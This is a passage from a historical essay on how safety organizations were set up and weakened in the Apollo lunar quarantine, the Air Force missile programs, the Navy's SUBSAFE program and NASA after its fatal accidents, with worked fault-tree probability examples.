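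The narrow question of laboratory safety had an advantage, since scientists could agree on airlocks far sooner than on the ethics of altering human genes. Fredrickson's reply is weaker on who should settle the wider questions, because a committee that approves safe laboratories has no obvious reason to ask whether an experiment is worth doing.

### A quarantine for the Moon

The fear of lunar microbes also began with a forecast. In 1962 the astronomer Carl Sagan warned of a remote possibility that astronauts would bring deadly organisms back from the Moon. Most scientists thought the Moon was lifeless, but Prologue Magazine explains that no politician would publicly accept even a remote risk of human extinction.

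NASA was slow to plan for contamination from the Moon. In early July 1964, its design for a laboratory to receive Moon rocks included no quarantine, according to the chronology in the National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002). At the end of that month, a conference of scientists and officials concluded that nobody could rule out life on the Moon. They recommended isolating the astronauts for at least three weeks and examining the samples behind biological barriers.

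NASA's engineers in Houston argued that the lunar surface was surely sterile. A Public Health Service representative replied in September 1965 that an effective quarantine would be worth the money even if it cost $50 million.

In January 1966, three and a half years before Apollo 11 landed on the Moon, the government established the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination. "Back contamination" meant harm to Earth from material that a spacecraft brought home. NASA's crew-safety offices handled the separate problem of dangers to astronauts. The committee's chairman, David Sencer, came from the Public Health Service, but five of the 11 original members listed in *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of Apollo, worked for NASA.

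The committee's members represented agencies with strong legal powers. The Surgeon General could make and enforce rules to keep infectious diseases out of the United States, and the Department of Agriculture had similar authority over threats to plants and animals. In principle, either could have refused to let the astronauts or their samples into the country.

NASA spent more than 18 months negotiating limits on these powers. NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* (2015) describes the agreement the two sides signed on August 24, 1967. The agencies promised to take no action affecting the lunar program without a unanimous recommendation from the committee. NASA had seats on the committee, so it could now veto any attempt to stop the program. In return, NASA agreed to consult the committee before doing anything that might weaken the quarantine, unless mission safety required it.

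### The hatch in the ocean

The committee's hardest dispute with NASA was over how the astronauts should leave the capsule after splashdown. The committee wanted a ship to lift the sealed capsule out of the Pacific with the astronauts still inside, so that they could go directly into a quarantine trailer. NASA wanted them to open the hatch at sea and leave by raft and helicopter.

NASA had good reasons. The capsule would quickly overheat in tropical waters without outside air. The Navy's cranes could safely lift no more than 32,000 pounds, while a capsule swinging in eight-foot waves might exert a load of 44,000 pounds. A ship could also hit the capsule, as had happened before.

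Filtering the capsule's air was also difficult. A filter that caught 99.9 percent of bacteria would have cut the airflow by about 83 percent. A fan strong enough to restore the airflow would have used 325 watts instead of 15 and added about 470 pounds to the spacecraft.

The committee (ICBC) accepted NASA's plan in October 1966 but asked again for a filter in February 1968. Wolf Vishniac, the member from the National Academy of Sciences, suggested that divers attach one from outside after splashdown. NASA rejected this as dangerous for the divers. Vishniac complained that Apollo was "moving at a pace which we [ICBC] can not stop".

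In April 1969 Sencer wrote to NASA's administrator that opening the capsule at sea violated the concept of biological containment, but he agreed to the plan provided that the astronauts followed strict cleaning procedures. The committee won one improvement. A diver would now throw isolation suits into the capsule for the crew to put on before climbing out.

### Getting the laboratory ready

The committee had more influence over the Lunar Receiving Laboratory, the Houston building where the astronauts and Moon rocks would stay in quarantine. NASA had modeled the laboratory partly on Fort Detrick, formerly Camp Detrick, and needed the committee to certify it.

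Congress approved the money in 1966, after a House subcommittee had first refused, and the building opened in June 1967. Making it work took much longer. In late 1968, an inspection team that included staff from Fort Detrick found 72 changes that NASA had to make and 91 that were desirable. The autoclaves, which sterilize equipment with steam, and the gloves that technicians were supposed to use to handle Moon rocks kept failing.

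After a month-long rehearsal in the spring of 1969, Sencer threatened in a letter to withhold certification. He signed it as Assistant Surgeon General and head of the national disease center rather than as the committee's chairman, and added that the Public Health Service was preparing to use other facilities. NASA then made his demands a high priority and repaired the autoclaves. The threat worked because it set conditions for the laboratory without requiring NASA to redesign the spacecraft or postpone the launch.

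The committee's checks were still limited. Its inspectors visited in late May and listed what needed fixing, but nobody on the committee planned to return and confirm that NASA had done the work. NASA ran another rehearsal in June. The technical staff found it as unsatisfactory as the earlier one, but the laboratory's temporary director, a senior manager from the space center, declared it a success.

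### What happened in July 1969

In a paper for the journal *Isis*, Dagomar Degroot, an environmental historian at Georgetown University, used archival records to reconstruct the quarantine that followed Apollo 11's splashdown on July 24. The paper shows that NASA's protections were inadequate "to a degree not widely known before", as Scoles reports in *Cosmic luck*.

The first breaches happened before the astronauts reached Houston. The capsule released air into the atmosphere as it descended, and the crew opened the hatch in the ocean. When they took off their isolation suits, they found salt water inside, so the suits had probably leaked.

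More containment failures followed in the laboratory. A photography technician picked up a film magazine and got Moon dust on his bare hand, which sent him and his colleagues into quarantine with the astronauts. On July 27 a bag of lunar samples leaked. The next day a glove tore on a cabinet that held quail for biological tests, and on July 31 another glove failure put two more technicians in quarantine. In early August, contaminated liquid from an autoclave sprayed four people.

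Degroot concluded that the quarantine "looked like a success only because it was not needed", as quoted in IFLScience's *After returning from the Moon, the Apollo 11 crew quarantined*. The National Research Council had reached a similar conclusion in 2002, writing that if the Moon had harbored lethal microbes, they would have infected Earth in both the Pacific and Houston.

The Council also found that many laboratory workers never reported breaches. They were confident that the Moon was sterile, and they knew that NASA had already opened the capsule at sea, where lunar dust blew into the ocean. It is hard to persuade people to put up with showers, gloves and delays in Houston after such a release.

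NASA's priorities were defensible, since its written guidelines put human life ahead of quarantine and the astronauts faced a real chance of drowning or overheating, while the lunar microbes were hypothetical. But an accident at sea could kill three astronauts, whereas an epidemic could kill millions, so the choice made sense only if the chance of dangerous life on the Moon was extremely small. NASA's engineers turned out to be right about that, but nobody could prove it beforehand, which is why the committee existed.

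### Founding a safety function early is not enough

These cases differ most in whether work continued while people were still arguing about safety. At Detrick, a new project had to wait until it had adequate equipment. The genetic engineers stopped the riskiest experiments before writing the rules, so the pause grew longer if the argument did. Apollo kept moving unless every agency on the committee, including NASA, agreed to intervene.

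President Kennedy had also promised a landing before the end of the 1960s, which left little time to deal with safety problems. The National Research Council concluded that this deadline and the program's momentum forced the committee to accept "halfway measures".

The committee also began work after NASA had designed the capsule, though long before the landing. An early version of the capsule made its first unmanned test flight in February 1966, a month after the committee was created. By the time the committee asked again for a filter in 1968, the space center had committed to the mission plan. NASA could still change a laboratory in Houston, but it was too late to change most of the spacecraft.

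Even the laboratory's paperwork was finished late. The committee granted its certification on June 5, 1969, but managers still had to sign a certificate of readiness for each test area. They signed the last one less than 24 hours before splashdown, when the astronauts were already on their way home.

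## Why did the missile and submarine programs reorganize for safety after losses?

The US Air Force set up a system safety office for its ballistic missiles in July 1960, after years of aircraft crashes and missile explosions. The US Navy created SUBSAFE, its submarine safety program, in June 1963, less than two months after the submarine USS Thresher sank with everyone aboard. Both services had earlier warnings. Engineers had been asking for safety groups since the 1940s, and inspectors had found bad pipe joints on Thresher before its last voyage.

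### Missiles without a safety group

In a paper presented to a meeting of aeronautical engineers in 1946, William Stieglitz said that an aircraft manufacturer needed a safety group as much as it needed a stress or weight group. The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) treats the paper as a landmark. A decade later, the Atlas and Titan programs still had no such group and left safety to each designer.

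The schedule made this riskier. Leveson (2020) explains in *Safety III* that the Air Force wanted a nuclear deterrent quickly, so it built the missiles and their bases while it was still testing the design and training crews. Officers expected to pay for many corrections later and accepted that expense to save time. The San Diego Air and Space Museum reports that in 1960, the first five Atlas launches directed by Strategic Air Command, which operated the missiles, all failed.

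The most advanced model, the Atlas F, was stored in an underground silo with its kerosene fuel already loaded. Liquid oxygen, at minus 297 degrees Fahrenheit, boils away, so the crew had to add it just before launch. An elevator then raised the missile to the surface. Crews rehearsed this procedure with the warhead removed, then lowered the missile and drained the oxygen.

The Air Force fielded 72 Atlas F missiles, according to the National Park Service. Within about 18 months of the fleet becoming operational, four of them exploded during rehearsals and wrecked their silos, though nobody was hurt. In *LOX and RP-1*, Simpson (2006) reconstructs the accidents from Senate hearings.

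| Date | Air base | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| June 1, 1963 | Walker, New Mexico | Contaminated oxygen or broken bolts in a filter started a fire |
| February 13, 1964 | Walker, New Mexico | An overheated generator ignited spilled fuel |
| March 9, 1964 | Walker, New Mexico | Liquid oxygen hit the support cables, which broke and dropped the missile |
| May 14, 1964 | Altus, Oklahoma | Oxygen leaked from a misaligned connection |

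The February accident shows how a hazard can arise from interactions between parts that different people designed. After a spill, the squadron commander shut off a power circuit labeled "nonessential". The circuit powered the silo's main exhaust fan, the fire-spray pump and the generators' cooling pumps. A generator overheated and set fire to the fuel vapor. The fire burned through wires, causing a valve to open and release the oxygen. Investigators blamed the commander's decision but also found design faults in the wiring panel and the fuel drain.

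Leveson writes that the Air Force had planned to use the Atlas F for at least ten years but retired it after less than two, mainly because its safety problems were too expensive to fix. Safety was probably not the only reason. The Air Force retired the other Atlas models and the Titan I on much the same schedule, and Air Force Global Strike Command describes liquid fuel as the Atlas's largest shortcoming. Its replacement, Minuteman, burned solid fuel and didn't need to be fueled before launch.

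### Which losses came first?

System safety began before the silo explosions that are a famous part of its history. When the first silo blew up, the Air Force's missile safety office was almost three years old, and its first system safety specification, issued in April 1962, was 14 months old.

The missile programs reorganized after a series of losses. Gordon (1964), in *Engineering Safety into Missile-Space Systems*, attributed the new discipline to "costly missile mishap experience". Liquid-fueled missiles had often exploded during development. Leveson points out that the Air Force had blamed most aircraft crashes on pilots, but missiles had no pilots to blame. Investigators had to look at design and management instead.

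The 1962 specification applied only to ballistic missiles. It told contractors to analyze and classify hazards, then deal with them in a fixed order of preference:

1. Design the system to minimize the hazard.
2. Add a safety device.
3. Add a warning device.
4. Write a special procedure.

A military specification of September 1963 extended the approach to aircraft, spacecraft and electronics. It appeared three months after the first silo explosion but was based mostly on the 1962 rules. In July 1969 a new standard, MIL-STD-882, covered all the armed services and the whole life of a system. By then system safety specialists had a professional body, and the International System Safety Society dates that body's founding to December 1963.

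These documents gave safety staff power through contracts. A contractor's safety plan needed Air Force approval, and in the fall of 1962 the director of the Minuteman program required contractors to deliver system safety work. But the Air Force Safety Agency lists among the founding principles that safety competes with a program's other goals and does not override them. The final decision on a risk therefore stayed with managers who were also responsible for cost and schedule.

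### What system safety meant on Minuteman

The Air Force ordered a safety review of Minuteman while it could still change the missile, but later than it should have. In July 1961 it asked a committee under James Fletcher, of the Space General Corporation, to examine the launch system. The system was highly automated and linked the 50 missiles in each squadron, so one fault might affect all 50.

The Air Force Ballistic Systems Division's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961) concluded that engineers could have included all of its proposed safety features when the Air Force conceived the system two or three years earlier. By 1961 a major change could take two years to test and approve, and the Air Force planned to activate a new wing of missiles every three months. The officers in charge of the schedule were "necessarily reluctant to recommend changes".

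The Defense Department's safety rules did not fit this timetable either. They called for only one study more than 90 days before a weapon entered service. The committee thought most of the studies had to start about three years ahead, because changing a machine takes longer than changing a procedure.

The safety work on Minuteman had four parts:

1. **Listing the hazards.** Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories defined an accidental launch as unintended ignition of the missile's first stage. They distinguished an explosion inside a closed silo from a missile that left the silo, and reviewed the conceivable causes.
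2. **Drawing a fault tree.** They put the accident at the top of a diagram and worked down to the faults that could cause it. Ericson (1999) credits the method to H. Watson and A. Mearns at Bell, around 1961.
3. **Changing the design.** The Fletcher committee first considered posting someone beside each silo with a switch that cut power to the igniter. This would have doubled operating costs over five years. The committee instead recommended a remote version, the Launch Enable System, which kept a missile disabled until a separate signal arrived.
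4. **Verifying the result.** Boeing combined fault trees from seven contractors, including itself, and calculated the probability of an accidental launch over the system's life. It compared the answer with a target and updated the analysis every quarter.

The committee recommended the Launch Enable System a year before Bell finished its study, and Bell's engineers then included the new equipment in their fault tree. They noted that its designers had designed it to default to the armed position if it failed, so that an enemy attack could not easily disable the missiles. This choice gave up some protection against accidents.

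### A fault tree in numbers

Bell's engineers introduced the method with a household hot-water tank, an example reprinted in Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*. The tank bursts (F) if the relief valve fails to open (A) and the heating fails to stop. The heating fails to stop if the temperature sensor (B), the controller (C) or the gas valve (D) fails. In the tree, an AND gate joins A to the heating faults, and an OR gate joins B, C and D:

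F = A × (B + C + D)

Suppose that in one year the relief valve has a 5 percent chance of failing, and the other three parts have chances of 1, 2 and 3 percent. If the faults are independent and unlikely, engineers can add the probabilities at an OR gate and multiply them at an AND gate:

F ≈ 0.05 × (0.01 + 0.02 + 0.03) = 0.003

The tank has about 3 chances in 1,000 of bursting that year. An engineer can now compare possible repairs. A gas valve that fails half as often lowers the risk by a quarter, to 0.00225. A second relief valve lowers it to 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.00015, one twentieth of the original risk.

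More frequent testing also helps, because the tank bursts only if the two kinds of fault exist at the same time. Boeing's plan gives the rate at which two independent faults overlap as

λ₁ × λ₂ × (τ₁ + τ₂)

where λ is how often each fault occurs and τ is how long it lasts. A stuck relief valve can go unnoticed until somebody tests it. A heating fault soon reveals itself, because a working relief valve floods the basement, so its τ is close to zero. If the percentages above are yearly failure rates and the owner tests the relief valve once a year, the result is again 0.05 × 0.06 × 1 = 0.003. With monthly tests it falls to 0.05 × 0.06 × 1/12 = 0.00025.

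The second relief valve is less useful if both valves can fail for the same reason. Suppose hard water has a 1 percent chance of blocking both. The chance that neither opens is then about 1.25 percent instead of the 0.25 percent the engineer calculated, so the tank is five times as likely to burst. Boeing's plan includes a proof that multiplying the two probabilities understates the risk whenever the same fault appears on both sides of an AND gate.

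The people closest to this work distrusted very small probability estimates. The Fletcher committee thought engineers were much more likely to have overlooked the worst failure than to suffer one whose probability they had calculated, so "probabilities that small have very little meaning." Bell's engineers warned that once people have a number, they tend to trust it and forget the assumptions behind it. A fault tree is probably more reliable for finding the parts that matter most than for predicting how often an accident will happen.

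System safety's overall effect on accidents is harder to measure, because nobody can count accidents that did not happen. The Air Force Safety Agency compared two Navy fighters with somewhat similar missions. Through 1981, the F-4, which had no formal system safety program, had 9.52 accidents from material failures per 100,000 flight hours, while the F-14, whose airframe had one, had 5.77. The agency cautions that newer technology and different contractors may explain part of the gap. The F-14's contractors spent about $5 million on system safety over ten years, but the aircraft still needed at least $110 million in safety modifications between 1973 and 1982.

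### The loss of USS Thresher

Thresher was the first of a new class of fast, deep-diving nuclear submarines. On April 10, 1963, it sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the northeastern United States, killing 112 Navy personnel and 17 civilians.

The Navy never established the exact cause. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave Congress the most likely sequence:

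1. At least one pipe joint failed, and seawater flooded the engine room.
2. The crew could not reach the equipment needed to stop the flooding.
3. Salt spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion.
4. The crew tried to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture froze in the air pipes and blocked them.

The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors were allowed to test joints with ultrasound, then a new technique, only as long as the work did not delay the ship. They tested 145 and found 14 percent substandard. If the other joints were no better, the submarine had more than 400 bad ones.

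### How SUBSAFE divides power

After the sinking, the Navy immediately restricted how deep its submarines could dive. It created SUBSAFE in June and issued the program's certification rules on December 20. SUBSAFE deliberately covers only keeping water out of a submarine and making sure the crew can recover if some gets in. Other Navy programs deal with fire, weapons and reactors.

As Sullivan described it in 2003, SUBSAFE splits power among three independent parts of the Navy's headquarters for ship systems:

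- The program manager controls cost, schedule and performance, and must also make sure that the submarine meets the rules.
- The technical authority sets the technical requirements and approves any exceptions.
- The safety and quality assurance office manages SUBSAFE and audits the organizations that do the work.

Before a new or overhauled submarine begins sea trials, the program manager presents the case for certifying it to a senior official. The other two authorities must agree and attend. Any of the three can stop the process until their objection is resolved, and a program manager who is running late cannot waive a requirement alone. SUBSAFE therefore combines stop authority with control over requirements. Eccles (2014), in *A Culture of Safety*, calls this three-way arrangement "balanced separation of authorities".

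Certification covers design, materials, fabrication and testing. It depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, which includes weld forms, pressure-test results and approved exceptions. Workers sign to confirm that they followed the requirements. The Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine and will not certify work without them, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". Under this rule, the Navy would not have certified the roughly 2,850 untested joints on Thresher without evidence that they were sound.

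The Navy also audits each submarine and, separately, the shipyards, contractors and offices that work on it. After sea trials, officials review the evidence again before allowing unrestricted operations. Later repairs to critical parts require new signed records.

The Navy created the independent safety and quality office in September 1985, 22 years after SUBSAFE began. Audits and equipment failures prompted a review in the mid-1980s, and the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 added urgency. The review found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success", and some people had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements.

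### Did SUBSAFE prevent more losses?

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. Between the start of SUBSAFE and Sullivan's testimony in 2003, it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Scorpion was not SUBSAFE certified, and the Navy had never lost a certified submarine.

At the earlier rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in those 40 years, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference. But other things changed besides SUBSAFE. The earlier period included two world wars and much older submarines, and an average over 48 years hides any improvement that had begun before Thresher sank. The Navy also introduced SUBSAFE across the whole fleet, so there is no similar group of submarines without it to compare against.

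The loss of Scorpion is weak evidence for or against SUBSAFE. Sullivan said the submarine, which was not certified, was probably lost for reasons SUBSAFE would not have addressed. If so, its loss does not show that certification works. The best case for SUBSAFE is that its rules target the failures that probably sank Thresher, and its auditors have found departures from those rules before they led to another sinking.

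### Why was the reactor under tighter control?

Thresher's reactor came under a much older system of control. Hyman Rickover founded the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, Naval Reactors, in 1948, about seven years before the first nuclear submarine, USS Nautilus, went to sea. He ran the program for 34 years.

NASA (2003), which studied the Navy's submarine programs as possible models for human spaceflight, found that Naval Reactors was responsible for every stage of a reactor's life, from design to maintenance. Important decisions needed agreement from the program manager and all the relevant technical managers. Naval Reactors had built safety into everyone's work so thoroughly that NASA's team considered a separate safety office "unnecessary". A Naval Reactors official helped check this description, so it may be flattering.

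Naval Reactors is therefore evidence that safety does not always require a dedicated team. Its main job was to produce working reactors, and the people who produced them also controlled the safety requirements. The Atlas program had also made safety everyone's job, with much worse results. Naval Reactors probably did better because it had strict written requirements, technical managers whose agreement was required, and a single organization that stayed responsible for the reactors after they entered service.

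The Navy likely had several reasons to control reactors earlier than hulls and pipes. Reactors were new, and a reactor accident in port could threaten a city, whereas a sinking mostly threatened the crew. The Navy had also been building submarines for decades and had kept operating them despite regular losses. But its long experience with shallower submarines was a poor guide to whether Thresher's pipe joints would withstand the heavy demands of deep dives.

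Responsibility for the rest of the ship was also more divided. Sullivan listed deficiencies in Thresher's specifications, construction, maintenance and operating procedures, which different groups handled. Before SUBSAFE, no organization had to gather evidence from all of them and decide whether the submarine was safe to dive.

Strict control of the reactor could not make up for this. According to the Navy's reconstruction, a pipe outside the reactor leaked, and the leak caused a reactor shutdown that left Thresher without propulsion when the crew most needed to reach the surface.

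## Why did NASA create or rebuild its safety organization after each fatal accident?

NASA reorganized its safety staff after each of the three accidents that killed astronauts in its spacecraft: the Apollo 1 fire in 1967 and the losses of the space shuttles *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. Each accident brought money and political support for safety work. Both faded as successful flights accumulated and budgets tightened, so the next investigators found many of the same weaknesses.

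### Before the Apollo fire

NASA had safety staff before 1967 but no strong central office. After its headquarters reliability office disappeared in 1963, contractors and project offices ran their own checks, an arrangement the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called a "loose federation".

Kennedy Space Center in Florida, which launched the spacecraft, had a safety office that reported directly to the center's director. Many later reformers wanted this reporting line. But the director's official files for 1966 contain no written reports from the office, according to American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, a history of the accident. The head of the office presumably reported orally, at irregular intervals.

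On January 27, 1967, Gus Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee entered an Apollo capsule at Kennedy to rehearse a countdown. The rocket carried no fuel, but the capsule was full of pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure. A fire started, probably from an electrical arc, and the three men died from breathing toxic gases. The hatch opened inward, so the rising pressure held it shut. Rescuers needed about five minutes to open it.

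NASA had not classified the Apollo 204 test as hazardous, a label it reserved for tests involving dangers such as fueled rockets, explosives or high-pressure tanks. No emergency teams were standing by, and the first firefighters took almost nine minutes to arrive. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) blamed complacency after years of successful tests and flights with pure oxygen. NASA officials also believed they had removed every possible source of ignition. This belief influenced the engineers' decision to reject a quick-opening hatch, which might have opened by accident in space.

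The danger was already known. In 1964 a medical researcher working for NASA warned that even supposedly flame-proof materials would burn in pure oxygen. That same year, a scientist at North American Aviation, which built the capsule, wrote that the fire hazard was especially great on the launch pad. Several oxygen fires broke out at other facilities between 1964 and 1966. Safety functions exist to do work such as applying these warnings to the countdown rehearsal, but nobody did so.

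### Jerome Lederer's office

After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA created an Office of Flight Safety, independent of the managers who ran the flights, to review design, manufacturing, testing and operations. It asked Jerome Lederer to set up and direct the office for manned spaceflight.

Lederer had worked on aviation safety for four decades. In 1926 he joined the US Airmail Service, where about one pilot in four died that year, usually in a fire after a crash. *Jerome F. Lederer* (Bushnell, 2007) describes a test in which Lederer ran an airplane down a ramp into a concrete wall at full power. Photographs showed fuel spilling onto the hot exhaust and catching fire, and Lederer redesigned the aircraft. He later worked for an aviation insurer and ran the Flight Safety Foundation, which shared safety information among competing airlines.

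At NASA, Lederer argued that engineers should build safety into a product from the beginning, and he rewarded people who admitted mistakes. His office was created too late to do this for the Apollo capsule, which already existed, but it was in place before the first crewed Apollo flight in October 1968. The fire had stopped crewed flights for about 20 months, which gave engineers time to make large changes. They strictly limited flammable materials in the cabin and designed a hatch that opened in three seconds. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences considered the limits on materials the most important improvement.

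The new office also gained some authority. At Kennedy, anyone who wanted to change a test procedure now needed its approval. Congress required separate safety offices at headquarters and the spaceflight centers, but their funding remained tied to the programs they oversaw.

Congress also created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which could have up to nine members, no more than four of them NASA employees. The panel could review plans and warn NASA's administrator about hazards, but it could not stop a flight.

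Lederer, who retired from NASA in 1972, thought the most compelling reason to improve safety was economic. He said the moral incentive after an accident was "more intense but relatively short lived."

### The silent safety program

The Space Shuttle first flew in April 1981, and NASA declared it operational in 1982, after four test flights. Several safety offices then lost staff or were reorganized, apparently because managers expected routine flights to need less checking.

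*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, and hot gas escaped through it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, heard many hours of testimony before it realized that nobody had mentioned NASA's safety staff. It titled one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program".

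The evening before the launch, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, held a teleconference with their manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, about the unusually cold weather. No one thought to invite a safety representative. The team that made the main decisions during the countdown didn't include one either.

The Rogers Commission found weaknesses at each level:

- **Headquarters.** The chief engineer was responsible for safety throughout NASA and had a staff of 20. One of them spent 25 percent of the time on Shuttle reliability and quality work, and another spent 10 percent. Together they amounted to about a third of one full-time job.
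- **Marshall.** The director of reliability and quality answered to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of the Shuttle hardware that the quality staff checked.
- **Kennedy.** Most safety groups answered to managers responsible for preparing the Shuttle for launch.
- **Johnson Space Center in Houston.** There were many safety engineers, but they lacked expertise in Marshall's hardware.

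Two panels could have compensated for this. The Shuttle's crew safety panel met 24 times between 1974 and 1978. When its chairman retired in 1981, NASA merged it into a subpanel that took over neither its members nor its work. This left the program without a focal point for flight safety in the year the Shuttle first flew. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel still existed, but the Commission found no sign that it had examined the booster joints.

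Safety staff also weakened the system. Until 1983, Marshall had to report safety problems and trends to the Shuttle program's managers in Houston. NASA dropped most of this requirement at the request of Johnson's safety director, who considered the old rules unproductive now that the Shuttle was operational. In 1984 and 1985, none of Marshall's monthly problem reports went to those managers.

### How O-ring damage came to seem normal

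The O-ring record is the best-known example of normalization of deviance, in which people come to see repeated departures from a safety rule as normal because no disaster has followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in a 1996 book about the decision to launch *Challenger*.

Hot gas was not supposed to damage the O-rings in the joints between the Shuttle's booster segments. Inspectors found one problem with these rings in the first nine flights. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, *Challenger*'s last, more than half of the flights had some O-ring erosion or gas leaking past the rings.

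Engineers studied the damage, estimated how much the seals could tolerate, and concluded that there was a margin of safety. When the next Shuttle landed safely, the flight seemed to confirm their estimate. Over time, they came to treat erosion as something to predict rather than a reason to stop flying.

By February 1985, reviewers at Marshall were forecasting that erosion of similar seals in the booster's nozzle would reach at most 0.070 inches on the main ring and 0.004 inches on the backup. On a flight that April, the main ring eroded 0.171 inches and the backup 0.032 inches, about 2.4 and 8 times the forecast maximums. Marshall placed a launch constraint, a formal notice of a problem serious enough to justify not launching, on the next six flights. It did not tell the program's senior managers, and the flights went ahead.

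One of the safety checks probably made the problem worse. Technicians tested the seals with pressurized gas, and NASA had raised the pressure for the segment joints from 100 to 200 pounds per square inch. The stronger test could blow holes in the putty that protected the O-rings, giving hot gas a path to them during launch. In the summer of 1985, project managers nevertheless told NASA's head of spaceflight that higher test pressure would reduce erosion in the nozzle joints. They had already used it on four of these joints, and all four had eroded.

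A run of successful flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose each launch had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster. The chance of 24 safe launches in a row would be

(24/25)²⁴ ≈ 0.38

An extremely dangerous vehicle could therefore have had more than a one-in-three chance of matching the Shuttle's record before *Challenger*. The erosion measurements were much more informative to engineers than that record because they showed the seals getting closer to failure on flights that ended safely.

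Nobody in Marshall's quality office had analyzed the trend. Its director, Wiley Bunn, told the Rogers Commission that his staff had the figures, and that when they were arranged properly, "the data just jumps off the page at you." The Commission concluded that a working safety program might have prevented the accident.

That is plausible but easier to say in hindsight. Engineers at Marshall and Morton Thiokol had given the O-rings considerable attention and still missed the significance of the trend. A quality office with a different boss but the same assumptions might have missed it too. NASA had decided in 1982 that the joint had no reliable backup seal, but the office kept mislabeling it as redundant in Marshall's problem reports, and it was still listed that way in one system five weeks after the accident.

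### The new office of 1986

The Rogers Commission recommended a headquarters safety office that had direct authority throughout NASA and was independent of its programs. In July 1986 NASA created an office for safety, reliability and quality under George Rodney, who came from the aerospace company Martin Marietta. Rodney reported directly to NASA's administrator, and his office took over the relevant work of the chief engineer's office, which NASA abolished.

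According to NASA's account of the reforms, each center also got a new safety director who reported to the center's director. Marshall and Kennedy moved their reliability and quality staff out of engineering. NASA expected its safety workforce to grow by about 24 percent in 1987 and 35 percent in 1988. It also put astronauts in important safety posts and set up a separate channel for employees who thought managers were not responding to a serious problem.

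Rodney could set policy, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later concluded that he never received the direct authority the Rogers Commission wanted. The centers' safety staff still depended on budgets that other people controlled.

GAO's *Space Program Safety* (1990), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the centers' safety offices received more than 90 percent of their money, about $124 million, from the projects they oversaw or from the headquarters offices that supervised those projects. At Marshall, Rodney's office supplied only $1.1 million of the $13.4 million safety budget. Johnson's safety director warned that "he who controls the funds also determines the content of the activity."

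Safety officials at Johnson told the auditors that the Space Station project office had seriously underfunded their work and refused their request for more money. They used other funds to pay for what they called a minimal program.

Even so, GAO found no case in which project funding had made safety work less effective, and it recommended central funding because of the potential for harm. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board made GAO's findings sound harsher by quoting GAO as concluding that NASA lacked "an independent and effective safety organization". In GAO's report, that sentence summarizes what the Rogers Commission had found about NASA before the 1986 reforms.

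NASA kept project funding, and the arrangement was still in place when *Columbia* was lost 13 years later.

### What had decayed by 2003

During *Columbia*'s launch on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Hot gas entered the damaged wing when the Shuttle returned on February 1, and the vehicle broke apart.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that cost-cutting had undone much of the reform that followed the 1986 Challenger accident, though it had expected to find a much stronger safety organization than the one NASA had then. In 1996 NASA began handing Shuttle operations and much of the responsibility for safety to a single contractor, United Space Alliance. The program cut mandatory government inspection points by more than half, NASA lost many of its experienced engineers, and by 2003 the Shuttle program manager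 had a safety staff of one.

Contractors were also doing less hazard analysis. From 2001, the program no longer required Boeing to study hazards across the whole Shuttle, only within its separate subsystems. Such studies can miss hazards that cross from one subsystem to another, such as foam from the tank damaging the wing.

In November 1996, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside review group, concluded that the new contract had not created unacceptable risks. In 1999, after several close calls, another outside team warned that the program was using past success to justify taking more risk.

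Foam had hit Shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem, much as they had come to treat O-ring erosion as normal. In October 2002 a piece struck one of the boosters. At the next flight review, managers repeated earlier arguments for accepting foam loss. That flight landed safely, and they did not discuss the strike at *Columbia*'s review. While *Columbia* was in orbit, the head of the mission management team looked up those arguments and called the reasoning "lousy" in an email.

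The Board also thought that the *Challenger* accident had focused managers' attention on the engines and boosters, so the danger from foam seemed minor by comparison. This is a typical weakness of fly-fix-fly.

During Columbia's final flight, a team of engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers refused. Without images that could have revealed the damage, the engineers had to show that the Shuttle was in danger. They used a computer model called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater was meant to model. Safety staff did not question this.

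### The technical authority and the engineering center

The Board wanted the independent technical authority to control requirements and waivers, look for trends, study hazards across the whole vehicle, run the hazard reporting systems and independently verify that each Shuttle was ready to launch.

Under this design, the authority's own analysts would have tracked O-ring erosion from flight to flight. Marshall alone could not have reclassified the damage as acceptable, and the managers responsible for the schedule could not have waived the requirement for an undamaged seal. But the authority would still have needed people who could recognize what the trend meant.

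The Board also recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own money and direct control over all Shuttle safety staff. The Rogers Commission had made a similar recommendation 17 years earlier. A NASA team created to apply the Board's findings to the rest of the agency agreed that NASA's safety and engineering organizations lacked authority and independence.

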